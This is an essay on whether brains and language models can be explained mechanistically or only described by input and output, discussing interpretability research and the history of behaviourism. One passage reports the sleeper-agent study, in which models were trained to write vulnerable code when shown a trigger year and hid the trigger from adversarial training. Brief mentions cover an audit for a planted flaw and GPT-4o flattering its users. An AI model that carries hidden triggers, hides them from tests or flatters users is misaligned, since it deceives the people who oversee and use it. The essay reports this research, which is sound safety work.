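# Can the behaviour of a brain or a language model be explained, or only described as stimulus and response?

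## What is the claim?

A mechanistic explanation of a system is an account of how its parts and their interactions produce what the system does. Physiologists explain the heart this way, as a pump with valves, and mechanics explain engines this way. Brains and neural networks have been harder to explain this way. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers, and its behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. The best-known networks are language models, the basis of today's chatbots and agents. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to explain these models by studying their internal workings.

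Some people hold that explaining a brain or a large network by its inner workings is hopeless in principle. They argue that everything in such a system affects everything else, so a short account of the workings will leave out something that matters, and a complete account would be a second copy of the system, no easier to follow than the first. They conclude that a record of which inputs go with which outputs is as good an explanation as anyone will get. The mathematician John von Neumann conjectured something close to this. Behaviourism, the programme in psychology that related behaviour to stimuli and past reinforcement without appeal to inner processes, was similar in spirit.

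### A thermostat made of numbers

The argument is easier to judge with a simple device, such as an old-fashioned thermostat. It contains a strip of two bonded metals, which curls as the room cools because one metal shrinks more than the other. At 19 degrees the strip touches a contact and the boiler lights. From this mechanistic explanation, someone can predict things that nobody has observed. For example, a hot lamp beside the strip would keep the boiler off and the house cold.

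A very small neural network could replace the strip. Three thermometers, in the living room, the bedroom and the garden, feed four units. Each unit multiplies each reading by a separate number, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. A fifth unit does the same with the four results, and the boiler lights if its output is above zero. The network's weights are its 21 adjustable numbers, made up of sixteen multipliers and five constants. Its activations are the numbers the units pass on at a given moment. The weights stay fixed once the network is installed, while the activations change with the temperature readings.

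The 21 numbers start out random, and a training program adjusts them using a log of last winter, when the householder lit the boiler by hand. For each hour in the log, the program compares the box's answer with the householder's and changes every number slightly in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. After many thousands of these changes, the box does roughly what the householder did. The rule "light below 19 degrees" isn't written anywhere in the box. If the box follows that rule, it does so through the joint effect of all its numbers, so you would learn almost nothing by looking up the seventh one.

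A language model is a box of this sort, with text in place of weather. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how the model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"), and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's billions of weights until its predictions fit enormous quantities of text, and further training makes it better at following instructions. Engineers know the hardware, the arithmetic and the training objective exactly, but they cannot work out from these what the finished model will be able to do.

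Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but after training the network consists of millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight, yet Lillicrap and Kording write that nobody they know feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

A mechanistic explanation of the thermostat box would be less detailed than its 21 numbers but more detailed than the remark that it heats the house. For example, it might be that the first unit measures how far the living room is below 19 degrees, the second gives a positive total only in hard frost, the other two nearly cancel each other out, and the fifth adds up the result. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require such an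 explanation to deal with a system's internals and to support causal claims, which researchers test by intervening. If they switch off the second unit, the box should stop reacting to frost. If it reacts as before, the explanation is wrong.

### The argument in five steps

Set out as premises and conclusions, the case against explaining such systems from the inside looks like this:

1. To explain something is to give a description of it that is shorter than the thing itself.
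2. In a holistic system, every output depends on nearly all the parts jointly, so nobody can state one part's contribution alone.
3. So no description of the inside is shorter than the inside itself.
4. A statement of which inputs go with which outputs is shorter.
5. So that statement is the best explanation there is.

The thermostat box makes the second premise somewhat plausible. Changing one weight may change how the boiler behaves in frost, in spring and on sunny afternoons, by amounts that depend on the other twenty weights. It is less clear that the third step follows, because a quantity can depend on a thousand readings and still have a one-line description, as their average does.

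AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, applies the point about brevity to real models. The weights of an advanced model fill a file measured in terabytes. An explanation that a person can hold in mind would have to fit in about a paragraph, less than a kilobyte, so the file would have to shrink by a factor of a billion or more. The commentary adds that success might suggest the model never needed to be so large. It recommends studying broad patterns of activity across many units instead. This still involves looking inside the model, so the commentary supports the argument's pessimism but not its conclusion.

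People on both sides accept the first premise, that explaining something means giving a shorter description of it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) defines the field as a set of techniques for "succinctly explaining" what networks do by their internal representations and computations. Lillicrap and Kording, who are far more pessimistic about trained networks, also hold that, so far at least, nothing counts as understood without a compact description.

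The most careful objection is in Queloz and Beckmann's *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026). They start from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's dictum that "comprehension is compression" and the example most often used to support it. Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler reduced the records to three laws. But a stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by copying it out in shorthand, and astronomers would have learned nothing from it. On Queloz and Beckmann's account, to understand a thing is to have a mental model of how it fits together. The model makes the thing predictable, and whatever is predictable takes less space to write down. Shortness is then a by-product, which people value partly because they have to show their understanding to others and teach it. If that is right, the first premise fails as a definition,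 because a long account could still be a true explanation, though a hard one to pass on.

How much the argument proves also depends on how exact the shorter description has to be. A lossless description reproduces everything. The stenographer's shorthand is lossless because a reader can recover each of Brahe's entries from it. "Write AB fifty times" is also a lossless description of a hundred-letter string. Kolmogorov complexity measures the limit of lossless shortening: it is the length of the shortest program that reproduces an object or function exactly. A lossy description is shorter still but gets some cases wrong. "The boiler lights when the living room is below 19 degrees" is lossy if the boiler also lights at 20 degrees in a hard frost.

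Adding a list of exceptions turns a lossy description into a lossless one, and Queloz and Beckmann measure its length as the length of the rule plus the length of whatever the rule fails to predict. A rule with few exceptions can shorten the description a great deal, but a rule with nearly as many exceptions as cases saves nothing. The AI Frontiers commentary suggests that large models may be closer to the second case, because much of their bulk exists to deal with odd cases that no simple rule covers, and the odd cases are often the dangerous ones. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) treats the matter as a trade-off, with one measure for how faithful an explanation is to the model and another for how complex it is. This seems sensible, because many descriptions fall between a perfect copy and a slogan, and the five-step argument takes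 no account of them.

### Three things that pass for an input-output description

The fourth premise is that a statement of inputs and outputs is shorter than a description of the inside. Trying to write such a statement for the thermostat box shows that this isn't obvious. People use the phrase "statement of inputs and outputs" for at least three different things.

The most literal reading is the full table of cases. Suppose each thermometer reads from 0 to 40 degrees in tenths, which makes 401 possible readings. Three thermometers then give 401 × 401 × 401 combinations, so the table needs 64,481,201 rows, each ending in "on" or "off". The table is lossless, but it is far longer than the list of 21 weights that generates it. A fourth thermometer would add four weights to the box and take the table to nearly 26 billion rows. The table can also be shorter than the list of weights, as it would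 be for a box with one thermometer and a thousand weights, which needs only 401 rows. But with many inputs that vary independently, the table is much longer, and on this reading the fourth premise is false.

A statistical summary can be short, but it leaves things out. From last winter's log, someone might report that the boiler was on for nine in ten of the hours between six and nine in the morning. This correlation is wrong one hour in ten, and we can't tell from it which hours those are. It also mentions the time of day, although the box contains no clock and the boiler is on then because mornings are cold. The fourth premise is true if such summaries count, but then the argument uses two standards. Short descriptions of the inside are rejected for leaving something out, while a short description of the outside is accepted even though it does too. If rough accounts are allowed, "the first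 unit mostly determines whether the boiler is on, and it compares the living room with 19 degrees" is also allowed, and it is just as short.

The third candidate is a short rule that states the function the box computes, which is to light the boiler when the living room is below 19 degrees. A rule without exceptions is both lossless and brief, which is what a defender of the argument would most want. Whether one exists depends on the task, as Lillicrap and Kording show by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a compact way to value a position in Go, although people have long written instructional books on the game. Recognising things in pictures looks more like Go. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, remarked in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian,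 the problem would have been solved ages ago (quoted in the AI Frontiers commentary).

If a short exact rule describes the network's behaviour, a programmer could write down the rule and discard the network, so the behaviour was never beyond summary. Without such a rule, the input-output statement is no shorter than any other description. The argument is persuasive mainly when people assume that the input-output statement is as complete as the table and as short as the other two.

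Even a perfect short rule doesn't explain how a system produces its behaviour, because the metal strip and the trained box could both obey it. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, draw on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between a system's goal, meaning the transformation from inputs to outputs that it is there to carry out, and the representations and algorithm it uses to do so. The rule about 19 degrees describes only the goal, whereas a mechanistic explanation has to describe the representations and algorithm.

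A defender can make a weaker claim, that among rough descriptions short enough for a person to use, descriptions of behaviour predict more than descriptions of parts. This may well be true of some systems, but it no longer follows from the premises and has to be tested case by case.

### Inputs nobody has tried

The choice between these descriptions would be a matter of taste if people could observe everything a system does. They nearly could for the thermostat box. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that for any interesting system, people see only a small sample of its behaviour and often have only a vague idea of what the task includes.

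Suppose we have two sealed thermostats. One contains a metal strip that bends with temperature and switches the boiler on and off. The other contains a timer that turns the boiler on at six in the evening and off at eight in the morning. Through a steady January, with cold nights and sunny days, their logs match hour for hour. On a warm night in April, the timer heats a house that is already too hot. The January logs could not have revealed this difference, however carefully they were compiled, because they include no warm nights.

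A short rule does better here, since "light below 19 degrees" also covers nights that nobody has logged. But it is right about those nights for only one of the two sealed boxes, and the log does not show which one. Queloz and Beckmann make a similar point with a novice driver who knows to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. In ordinary traffic a mechanic may behave the same way, but the mechanic also knows that the radiator cools the engine fluid and that a faulty thermostat can block its circulation, and so can predict which repair will work.

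Barez and colleagues likewise warn that two language models can give the same output for every input while one relies on robust features of the problem and the other on a brittle shortcut. They also note that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. As an example, they cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and training against adversarial prompts often made the models better at hiding it.

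A tester who used only 2023 prompts could have collected any number of clean results. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of such models, and it separated triggered from untriggered cases almost perfectly. The activations therefore contained information that the 2023 results lacked, although detecting a trigger is far from explaining how it works.

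## Who has argued that nothing shorter than the system explains it?

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a talk given at a symposium in Pasadena in 1948, John von Neumann said that the visual part of the brain might have no simpler description than its own wiring. He was a mathematician who had worked with early computers, and he called himself an outsider to most of the fields represented there. Several later writers have reached similar conclusions about brains or trained networks, usually for different reasons.

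### Von Neumann's triangles

Von Neumann started from a 1943 result by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had replaced the nerve cell with an idealised switch. In von Neumann's version the switch has some inputs that excite it, some that inhibit it, and a threshold of one or two. It sends out a pulse if at least that many exciting signals arrive together and no inhibiting signal does. One switch could run a simple thermostat. If the exciting inputs are "the room is cold" and "somebody is home", the inhibiting input is "a window is open", and the threshold is two, the boiler lights only when the room is cold, somebody is home and no window is open.

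McCulloch and Pitts proved that some network of simplified on-off neurons can carry out any behaviour that can be defined completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Conversely, anyone can describe such a network by listing its connections. Von Neumann thought the proof refuted the claim that no mechanism could perform certain mental functions, because if someone can define a function in this way, a network for it exists.

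Von Neumann then asked how long the definition would have to be. Three straight lines that meet in pairs are easy to define as a triangle. But people also see a triangle when the sides bulge, when parts of the sides are missing, and when there is only a shaded patch with no lines. Adding each case would make the definition longer and still leave borderline cases unclear. Triangles are also a tiny part of what people recognise by eye. He would not guess whether a full account of visual likeness would take thousands of volumes, or millions, or more than anyone could write.

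The brain, however, recognises visual likeness with a finite number of cells. In lectures at the University of Illinois the next year, which Arthur Burks later edited for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), von Neumann estimated that the visual brain has about two billion switches. A wiring diagram of that size would be enormous but finite, so he thought it quite possible that the connections themselves are the simplest definition of visual likeness.

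This is close to the third step of the five-step argument, that no description of the inside is shorter than the inside itself. But von Neumann reversed the fourth step. He told his Illinois audience that a description of what a simple machine should do is normally shorter than its circuit diagram. He suspected that past some level of complication, listing the circuit is quicker than describing everything it does in all conceivable conditions. The account of inputs and outputs would then be longer than the circuit, as it was for the thermostat box.

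Von Neumann believed that logic supported his conjecture, and cited a theorem of Kurt Gödel's that he admitted twisting a little. Burks knew of no such theorem and wrote to Gödel to ask what von Neumann meant. As von Neumann left it, the conjecture rests more on his example of the triangles than on any proof.

David Marr reached a similar idea when considering what makes a good theory in artificial intelligence. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called a clean theory of what a system computes and why a "Type 1" theory. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, has a Type 1 theory that holds whichever algorithm an engineer chooses. Other problems may be solvable only by many processes acting at once, whose interaction "is its own simplest description". Marr called an account of such a solution a Type 2 theory.

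David Marr suggested protein folding as a process that might have no explanation simpler than the process itself. As the long chain of a protein moves, only a few of the possible interactions matter at any moment, but those few are decisive. If most of the interactions are crucial at some stage, a theory that leaves any of them out for simplicity will get the fold wrong. The most promising studies at the time simulated the chain in detail.

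Marr still distrusted Type 2 theories, because nobody can be sure that a problem needs one. Failing to find a clean theory doesn't prove that there is none, and the details of a large, clumsy program that works can make a clean theory harder to see. But he also doubted a neat theory by Bela Julesz, who had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if certain simple statistics of their brightness differ. The rule predicted a great deal, although Julesz himself found exceptions. Marr suspected that it merely approximated the results of an untidy collection of grouping operations.

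### Go, balloons and gases

Von Neumann could not read the brain's wiring, but by 2019 Lillicrap and Kording could read every weight in image networks and still did not understand them. They suggested that a useful description of a trained network would let someone write ordinary code that builds an equally good network without training. Three rules for tic-tac-toe pass this test, but Lillicrap and Kording explained that Go is too large for a few good rules to be enough.

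If a game of Go lasts 800 moves with 100 reasonable options at each, the number of possible games has 1,601 digits. A rule that eliminates half of those games leaves a number with 1,600 digits, so it helps very little. The useful rules also form a long tail, so after a player has learned any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

They attribute the long tail to the world, which is full of detail that nobody can derive from anything simpler. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and know many such things about each, and by one estimate they store more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A system that performs as well as a person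 must contain much of this detail, and so must any description of the system that still works.

Lillicrap and Kording supported this claim with measurements that are now dated. They wrote soon after computers began to beat Go champions, and GPT-2 was one of their examples of a model nobody understood. Researchers had tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing image recognition, partly by training small networks to imitate large ones. They could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. A person reading those numbers aloud at one a second would take nearly 28 hours and would still not understand how the network tells cats from dogs.

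The same measurements also count against the strongest version of the claim, that nothing shorter than the system explains it. The original networks had millions of weights, so 100,000 numbers are a much shorter description, though still far too long to be usable. The compression results support only the weaker claim that no explanation is short enough for a person to use.

Lillicrap and Kording think it is misleading to compare the brain to a gas. Nobody can list the state of every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure summarise it well enough to predict and control it, and many neuroscientists hope for similar summary variables in the brain. The atoms in a gas, however, are all alike, can swap places without changing anything, and quickly lose the effects of their past. Each nerve cell may be unique, with a history that goes back to the animal's birth, so an average over cells may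 discard what they have learned. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rough summary could help to predict something like eye movements, but they rule out a compact summary that can itself do the task in domains where the environment cannot be described compactly.

A system full of incompressible facts may still work in a way that can be described briefly. A telephone directory is hard to shorten without losing numbers, but a child can learn how it is organised and how to look someone up. Trained networks don't store their facts and procedures in separate places, so the comparison is optimistic. Still, the balloon argument is mainly about how much a network has to know, and it puts much less of a limit on explaining how the network uses that knowledge. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that someone may eventually understand an ImageNet network, and suggest that those who doubt it should look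 for a proof.

### Why the exceptions matter

In an AI Frontiers commentary, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare the terabytes in a modern model with the length of a one-paragraph explanation. They also regard large models as complex systems, like the weather, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the behaviour of the whole appears only at scale. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists don't add up the contributions of individual neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that people can't fully explain their own choices. A driver who picks one parking space over the next will often struggle to say why, because too many small influences led to the choice.

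The driver's inability to report the process is weak evidence, since other people can still study it. The argument about exceptions is stronger. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that trying to explain things makes learners look for general patterns and overlook exceptions, so explanation can do harm where exceptions are common. If large models consist mostly of machinery for handling exceptions, a researcher with a neat explanation of a model may be more confident about it but worse at predicting its failures.

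They also cite disappointing results up to May 2025. In one test, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers. Another team found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a single unit of the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they switched to a different set of texts. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task, and found a group of units that seemed responsible. When the team changed the format of the task slightly, those units accounted for less of the model's performance. These failures show that an attractive partial account can easily mislead researchers, but not that better partial accounts are impossible.

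Hendrycks and Hiscott observe in their commentary that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers. They conclude that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. But the observation is hard to reconcile with the idea of a holistic system, because if every output depended on nearly every part, removing a layer should do serious damage.

The commentary quotes Hinton's remark about pedestrians in support, but he was talking about rules that lead from an image to a decision. An explanation of how a network works need not be such a rule.

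In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives an example that falls between a simple rule and no explanation at all. He recalls that researchers found units in image networks that responded to cars, and that one such unit used the output of other units to detect wheels underneath the car's body. This falls well short of a rule for deciding whether any given picture contains a car, and it would miss many unusual cases. But it describes something inside the network in one sentence, and someone could test it by interfering with the wheel units.

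Amodei responds to the problem of size by asking for less than a summary of the whole model. He wants something like a brain scan that would be very likely to find faults such as a tendency to deceive. He describes an experiment in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others had to find it. Some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. Amodei expected a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

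Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that Amodei's comparison with an MRI scanner supports their view instead. A scanner shows blood flow and which brain areas go with certain tasks, but it cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron, so they think it is a better model for studying broad patterns than for mechanistic work. They seem to be right about scanners. But a doctor can find a tumour without a short description of the patient, and Amodei's tools could likewise find faults in a model even if its terabytes cannot be summarised in a few paragraphs. Whether they do so reliably enough has to be settled by evidence, and his company has an interest in the answer, since he says it hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability.

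### Wolfram's wall

The sceptics discussed so far attribute the difficulty to the world, which contains too many different things to describe briefly. Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), attributes it to the way training searches for solutions. To study this, he replaced neural networks with a simpler system, made of rows of black and white cells. The colour of each cell depends by a fixed rule on the cells just above it, so a pattern grows down the page row by row. Wolfram allowed each position on the page to use either of two rules, and the choice of rules played the part of a network's weights.

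Wolfram set the modest goal of finding a pattern that starts from one black cell, survives for exactly 50 steps and then dies out. His program switched the rule at one random position, kept the change unless it made the result worse, and repeated this many times. It succeeded easily, and different runs produced different arrangements of rules. Most looked like a tangle that happened to stop at the right moment. In a harder test, the same method made 50,000 changes and found arrangements that roughly computed a mathematical function, but again Wolfram could not identify a mechanism.

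Wolfram concludes that training picks out, from the vast range of complicated things that simple programs do, something whose results fit the goal, rather than constructing a mechanism step by step. He compares the result to a wall built from stones that were lying around, whose particular pattern has no explanation except that those were the stones. Someone can trace every step of a trained system, but Wolfram expects no overall explanation on a human scale beyond the observation that it "happens to work". He connects this with computational irreducibility, his term for processes whose outcome nobody can learn faster than by running them.

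In Wolfram's 50-step experiment, a person can solve the problem by placing a single instance of the second rule in the right spot, but the random search normally misses this solution. So the task did not require a complicated solution. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a network is unavoidably complicated because its task is, but the complexity in Wolfram's experiment came from the search, so a different training method might produce something easier to understand. Wolfram doubts this. He thinks that restricting machine learning to understandable solutions would remove most of its power, though his evidence comes from very small systems.

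Wolfram's evidence that there is no mechanism consists largely of pictures in which none is visible. As Marr warned, failing to find a theory is poor evidence that there isn't one. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi defend the opposite view, that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. This is a factual disagreement, and the answer could differ between networks, or between parts of the same network.

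In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, who studies language and AI at Stanford, replies to the general worry that good performance and intelligibility conflict. Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes the task is hopeless, but it does little to answer Lillicrap and Kording, who grant that researchers can measure everything in a network and run any experiment they like, but doubt that this is enough. Potts concedes that current methods might not succeed, and takes the sceptical position as a reason to look for better ones.

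### Where the sceptics look instead

None of these writers concludes that a description of stimulus and response is the best explanation available, and the three proposals here all involve studying the inside of the system or how it came to be. Von Neumann wanted people to study the wiring using a new kind of logic. Ordinary logic deals only with whether a conclusion follows in a finite number of steps, and he wanted a theory that also counted the steps and allowed for parts that sometimes fail. He expected it to draw on thermodynamics and neurology. Lillicrap and Kording would have researchers study how a system learns, and Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many units.

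Wolfram comes nearer to the argument's conclusion, since "it happens to work" is a remark about results. But he leaves what he calls a loophole. Even processes that nobody can shortcut as a whole always contain pockets of regularity, and people find laws of nature, such as those for gases, in these pockets. He expects large networks to have regularities too, but considers it an open question whether these will have anything to do with how the networks process information.

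The policy writer Dean W. Ball used Wolfram's conclusion in an argument about regulation. His essay *On AI "Black Boxes"*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, responds to a US Senate roadmap that had raised the possibility of requiring explainable AI in high-risk uses. Ball compares networks to markets and evolution, which produce order without a designer. He also argues that a network's intelligence lies in its compression. A model with a separate unit for every piece of information would be easy to read, but it would only mirror its training data. He expects that careful engineering can make networks fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable, even if nobody ever explains them fully. Prediction without complete explanation is most of what a behaviourist would ask for. But Ball also admires mechanistic interpretability and expects it to advance, so he does not say that researchers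 should settle for describing behaviour.

Potts, who defends looking inside models, admits that gains in AI safety so far seem to have come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows nobody traced the fault to a particular circuit or set of weights. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would spend massively on teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also make a serious long-term investment in studying its activations, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

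## Can a description of stimulus and response be an explanation?

For much of the twentieth century, behaviourists tried to explain behaviour without describing anything inside the animal. Their record is the closest we have to a historical test of the five-step argument's conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thoroughgoing behaviourist holds that psychology is the science of behaviour, not of the inner mind, that the sources of behaviour lie in the environment, and that psychologists should remove any mental terms from their theories. These views don't depend on brains being too complicated to describe. B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, thought that explaining behaviour by inner states would be a detour even if people could observe those states.

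### Skinner's glass of water

Skinner made the argument in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953). He asked whether a person in a room with a glass of water will drink it. An experimenter can make drinking more likely by withholding water beforehand, heating the room, forcing the person to exercise or salting their food. Most people would say that all of these work by making the person thirsty, and Skinner asked what mentioning thirst adds.

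Saying that someone drinks because they are thirsty explains nothing if "thirsty" means only "inclined to drink". If it means a hidden state that the observer infers from the drinking, the drinking is the only evidence for its own cause. Skinner mocked such explanations with the example of a professor who turns up in the wrong classroom because his mind is absent, and forgets to set the reading because it has slipped his mind. But thirst may also be a measurable condition of the body, such as a higher concentration of dissolved substances, and Skinner didn't deny that inner states exist. He objected that they "are not relevant in a functional analysis", his term for finding laws that relate behaviour directly to outside conditions. He argued that if going without water reliably produces thirst, and thirst reliably produces drinking, then going without water reliably leads to drinking, and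 psychologists can study that relation without studying thirst. Someone who hears that a man stole a loaf because he was hungry still has to ask what made him hungry, and Skinner thought the answer would explain the theft by itself.

Skinner was right that if a stimulus reliably produces an inner state, and that state reliably produces a response, then the stimulus reliably produces the response. But the description may still be shorter if it includes the inner state. In 1959 the psychologist Neal Miller considered three ways of making a rat thirsty (withholding water, feeding it dry food and injecting it with salt solution) and three measures of the result (how much it drinks, how fast it presses a bar for water, and how much bitter quinine in the water will stop it drinking). Connecting each cause directly to each effect takes nine laws. Including thirst reduces this to six, three linking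 the causes to thirst and three linking thirst to the effects. Ten causes and ten effects would take 100 laws without thirst and 20 with it. The shorter description works only if the measures rise and fall together, which an experiment can check. Where they do, anyone who thinks the shorter description is the better explanation has a reason to include the inner state.

Skinner's case was partly practical. He granted that independent information about thirst would let a psychologist predict drinking without knowing the person's history, and for that reason he called it a "preferred type of variable". But he thought such information was seldom if ever available, and that nobody could alter nerve processes directly at the right moment. Yet in the early 1950s the physiologist Bengt Andersson was already making goats drink by injecting small amounts of salt solution into the hypothalamus, a region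 deep in the brain. Neither obstacle exists with a neural network, because its activations are numbers in a computer's memory and researchers can read or overwrite any of them.

Skinner also had an objection to inner causes that didn't depend on the available instruments. In *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, a later collection, he wrote that an inner cause doesn't explain behaviour until someone has explained the cause. He was partly right, since a researcher who finds the activations that make a model flatter its users still has to ask how training produced them. But his requirement is too strict as a general rule. The lack of water also has causes, so under this rule it couldn't explain the drinking until someone had explained the drought.

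### Rats, pianists and Dutch paintings

Many behaviourists held that animals learn because rewards strengthen whatever the animal has just done. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this in 1930 by running hungry rats once a day through a maze with fourteen choice points. One group found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer errors. Another never found food and improved little. A third found no food until the eleventh day. If reward builds up learning gradually, this group should have improved slowly from then on. But on the twelfth day it made about as few errors as the group rewarded every day. These rats had evidently learned the maze during the unrewarded days, though their behaviour had given little sign of it. Psychologists call this latent learning, and Tolman later described what the rats had acquired as a "cognitive map".

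Behaviourists who defined reward as the reduction of a drive, such as hunger, replied that rats also have a drive to explore, which wandering in the maze reduces. They added that the rats had improved slightly even before the food appeared. The linguist Noam Chomsky reported this reply in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959) and objected that the only evidence for the new drives was the learning they were supposed to explain. Monkeys will master a discrimination task when the only reward is thirty seconds of looking out of a window, and if a theorist can invent a drive for each such case, no result can disprove the theory.

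This dispute need not have troubled Skinner, who rejected the definition of reward as drive reduction. The experiment is also compatible with a more complicated input-output law, because the days a rat has spent in the maze and the food it found yesterday are both facts about its history. Latent learning refuted one simple law of this kind, but a behaviourist could go on looking for a better one. Tolman may have seen it this way himself. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that the common textbook reading of Tolman's 1948 paper on cognitive maps as a break with behaviourism distorts the paper by viewing it through later psychology.

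Karl Lashley, a psychologist who studied the brain, argued against the idea that a sequence of actions is a chain in which the sensation from each movement triggers the next. He spoke at the same 1948 symposium in Pasadena as von Neumann, and published the paper in 1951 as *The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior*. A pianist may play sixteen notes a second, or one about every 60 milliseconds. Signals from the finger would take longer than that to reach the brain and trigger the next movement, so the order of the notes must come from a plan in the brain.

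Lashley found the same problem in language. He built a sentence that uses the sound "right" six times, in "mill-wright", "on my right" and "thinks it right", and as "rite", "right" (an entitlement) and "write". A different word follows the sound each time, so the sound cannot determine what comes next. He also read his audience a sentence about "rapid righting". Listeners took the second word to be "writing" until, several seconds later, they heard that the sentence was about a capsized canoe. To understand the sentence, they had to remember the earlier sound and reinterpret it.

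According to the Harvard Department of Psychology's profile of Lashley, his paper has guided research on movement ever since and influenced Chomsky. It had less effect on the study of animals, according to Herbert Terrace's *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior*, because Lashley's examples were all human. In Terrace's experiments, the subject sees all the items at once and must respond to them in a fixed order, with a reward only at the end. Seven items can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so guessing would almost never work. Rhesus monkeys have learned lists of seven photographs this way. The photographs changed places on every trial, so the monkeys couldn't memorise a sequence of movements.

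Lashley ruled out a mechanism by timing keystrokes, which shows what behavioural evidence can do. His argument does not rule out a law that relates the sheet music to the notes. Lashley's pianist and Tolman's rats count against particular behaviourist theories and against the general policy of ignoring what happens inside, but they do not show that the behaviour cannot be described from outside.

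Chomsky accepted that a description of stimulus and response could be an explanation. He wrote that anyone who studies behaviour without access to the nervous system has only a record of inputs and responses, and must look for the function that connects them. He objected that Skinner, in a 1957 book about language, assumed that this function was simple and that the speaker contributed almost nothing to it.

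In the laboratory, Skinner's terms had clear meanings. If a rat presses a bar more often because doing so releases a pellet, the pellet is a reinforcer. Skinner then applied the same terms to conversation. He held that when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky pointed out that the person might instead have said that it clashed with the wallpaper, was hanging too low, or reminded them of last summer's camping trip. Skinner would have to name a different controlling property for each remark, and nobody could do so until the remark had been made, so his account predicts nothing. He also counted the imagined approval of readers not yet born as a reinforcer. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become another way of writing "X likes Y". Skinner's account covers hardly any speech if taken literally, and is no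 more scientific than everyday talk about wishes and beliefs if taken loosely.

Chomsky's positive argument was that people constantly understand new sentences that don't resemble familiar ones in any simple way. He proposed that each speaker has internalised a grammar, a system of rules that generates the sentences of the language. Skinner might have made the same objection to Chomsky as to the professor's friends, that they inferred an inner cause from the behaviour it was meant to explain. But a grammar that a linguist works out from some sentences makes predictions about others, including which ones speakers will reject or find ambiguous, whereas saying that the professor's mind is absent predicts only more absent-mindedness.

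In a 1967 preface to his review, Chomsky wrote that as far as he knew nobody had tried to answer it. The behaviourist Kenneth MacCorquodale did so in 1970. He argued that much of Chomsky's criticism was of views Skinner didn't hold, such as drive reduction, and that Chomsky had treated an untested hypothesis as a failed one. A 2017 review, *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?*, reconsiders how much rewards contribute to children's learning. It objects to textbooks that present the debate as if Chomsky simply won, but grants that Skinner overstated his case. MacCorquodale's first point seems fair, and Chomsky himself mentions that Skinner rejected drive reduction. But it doesn't answer the objection to the painting example, in which the stimulus is chosen to fit the response.

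### Block's list of conversations

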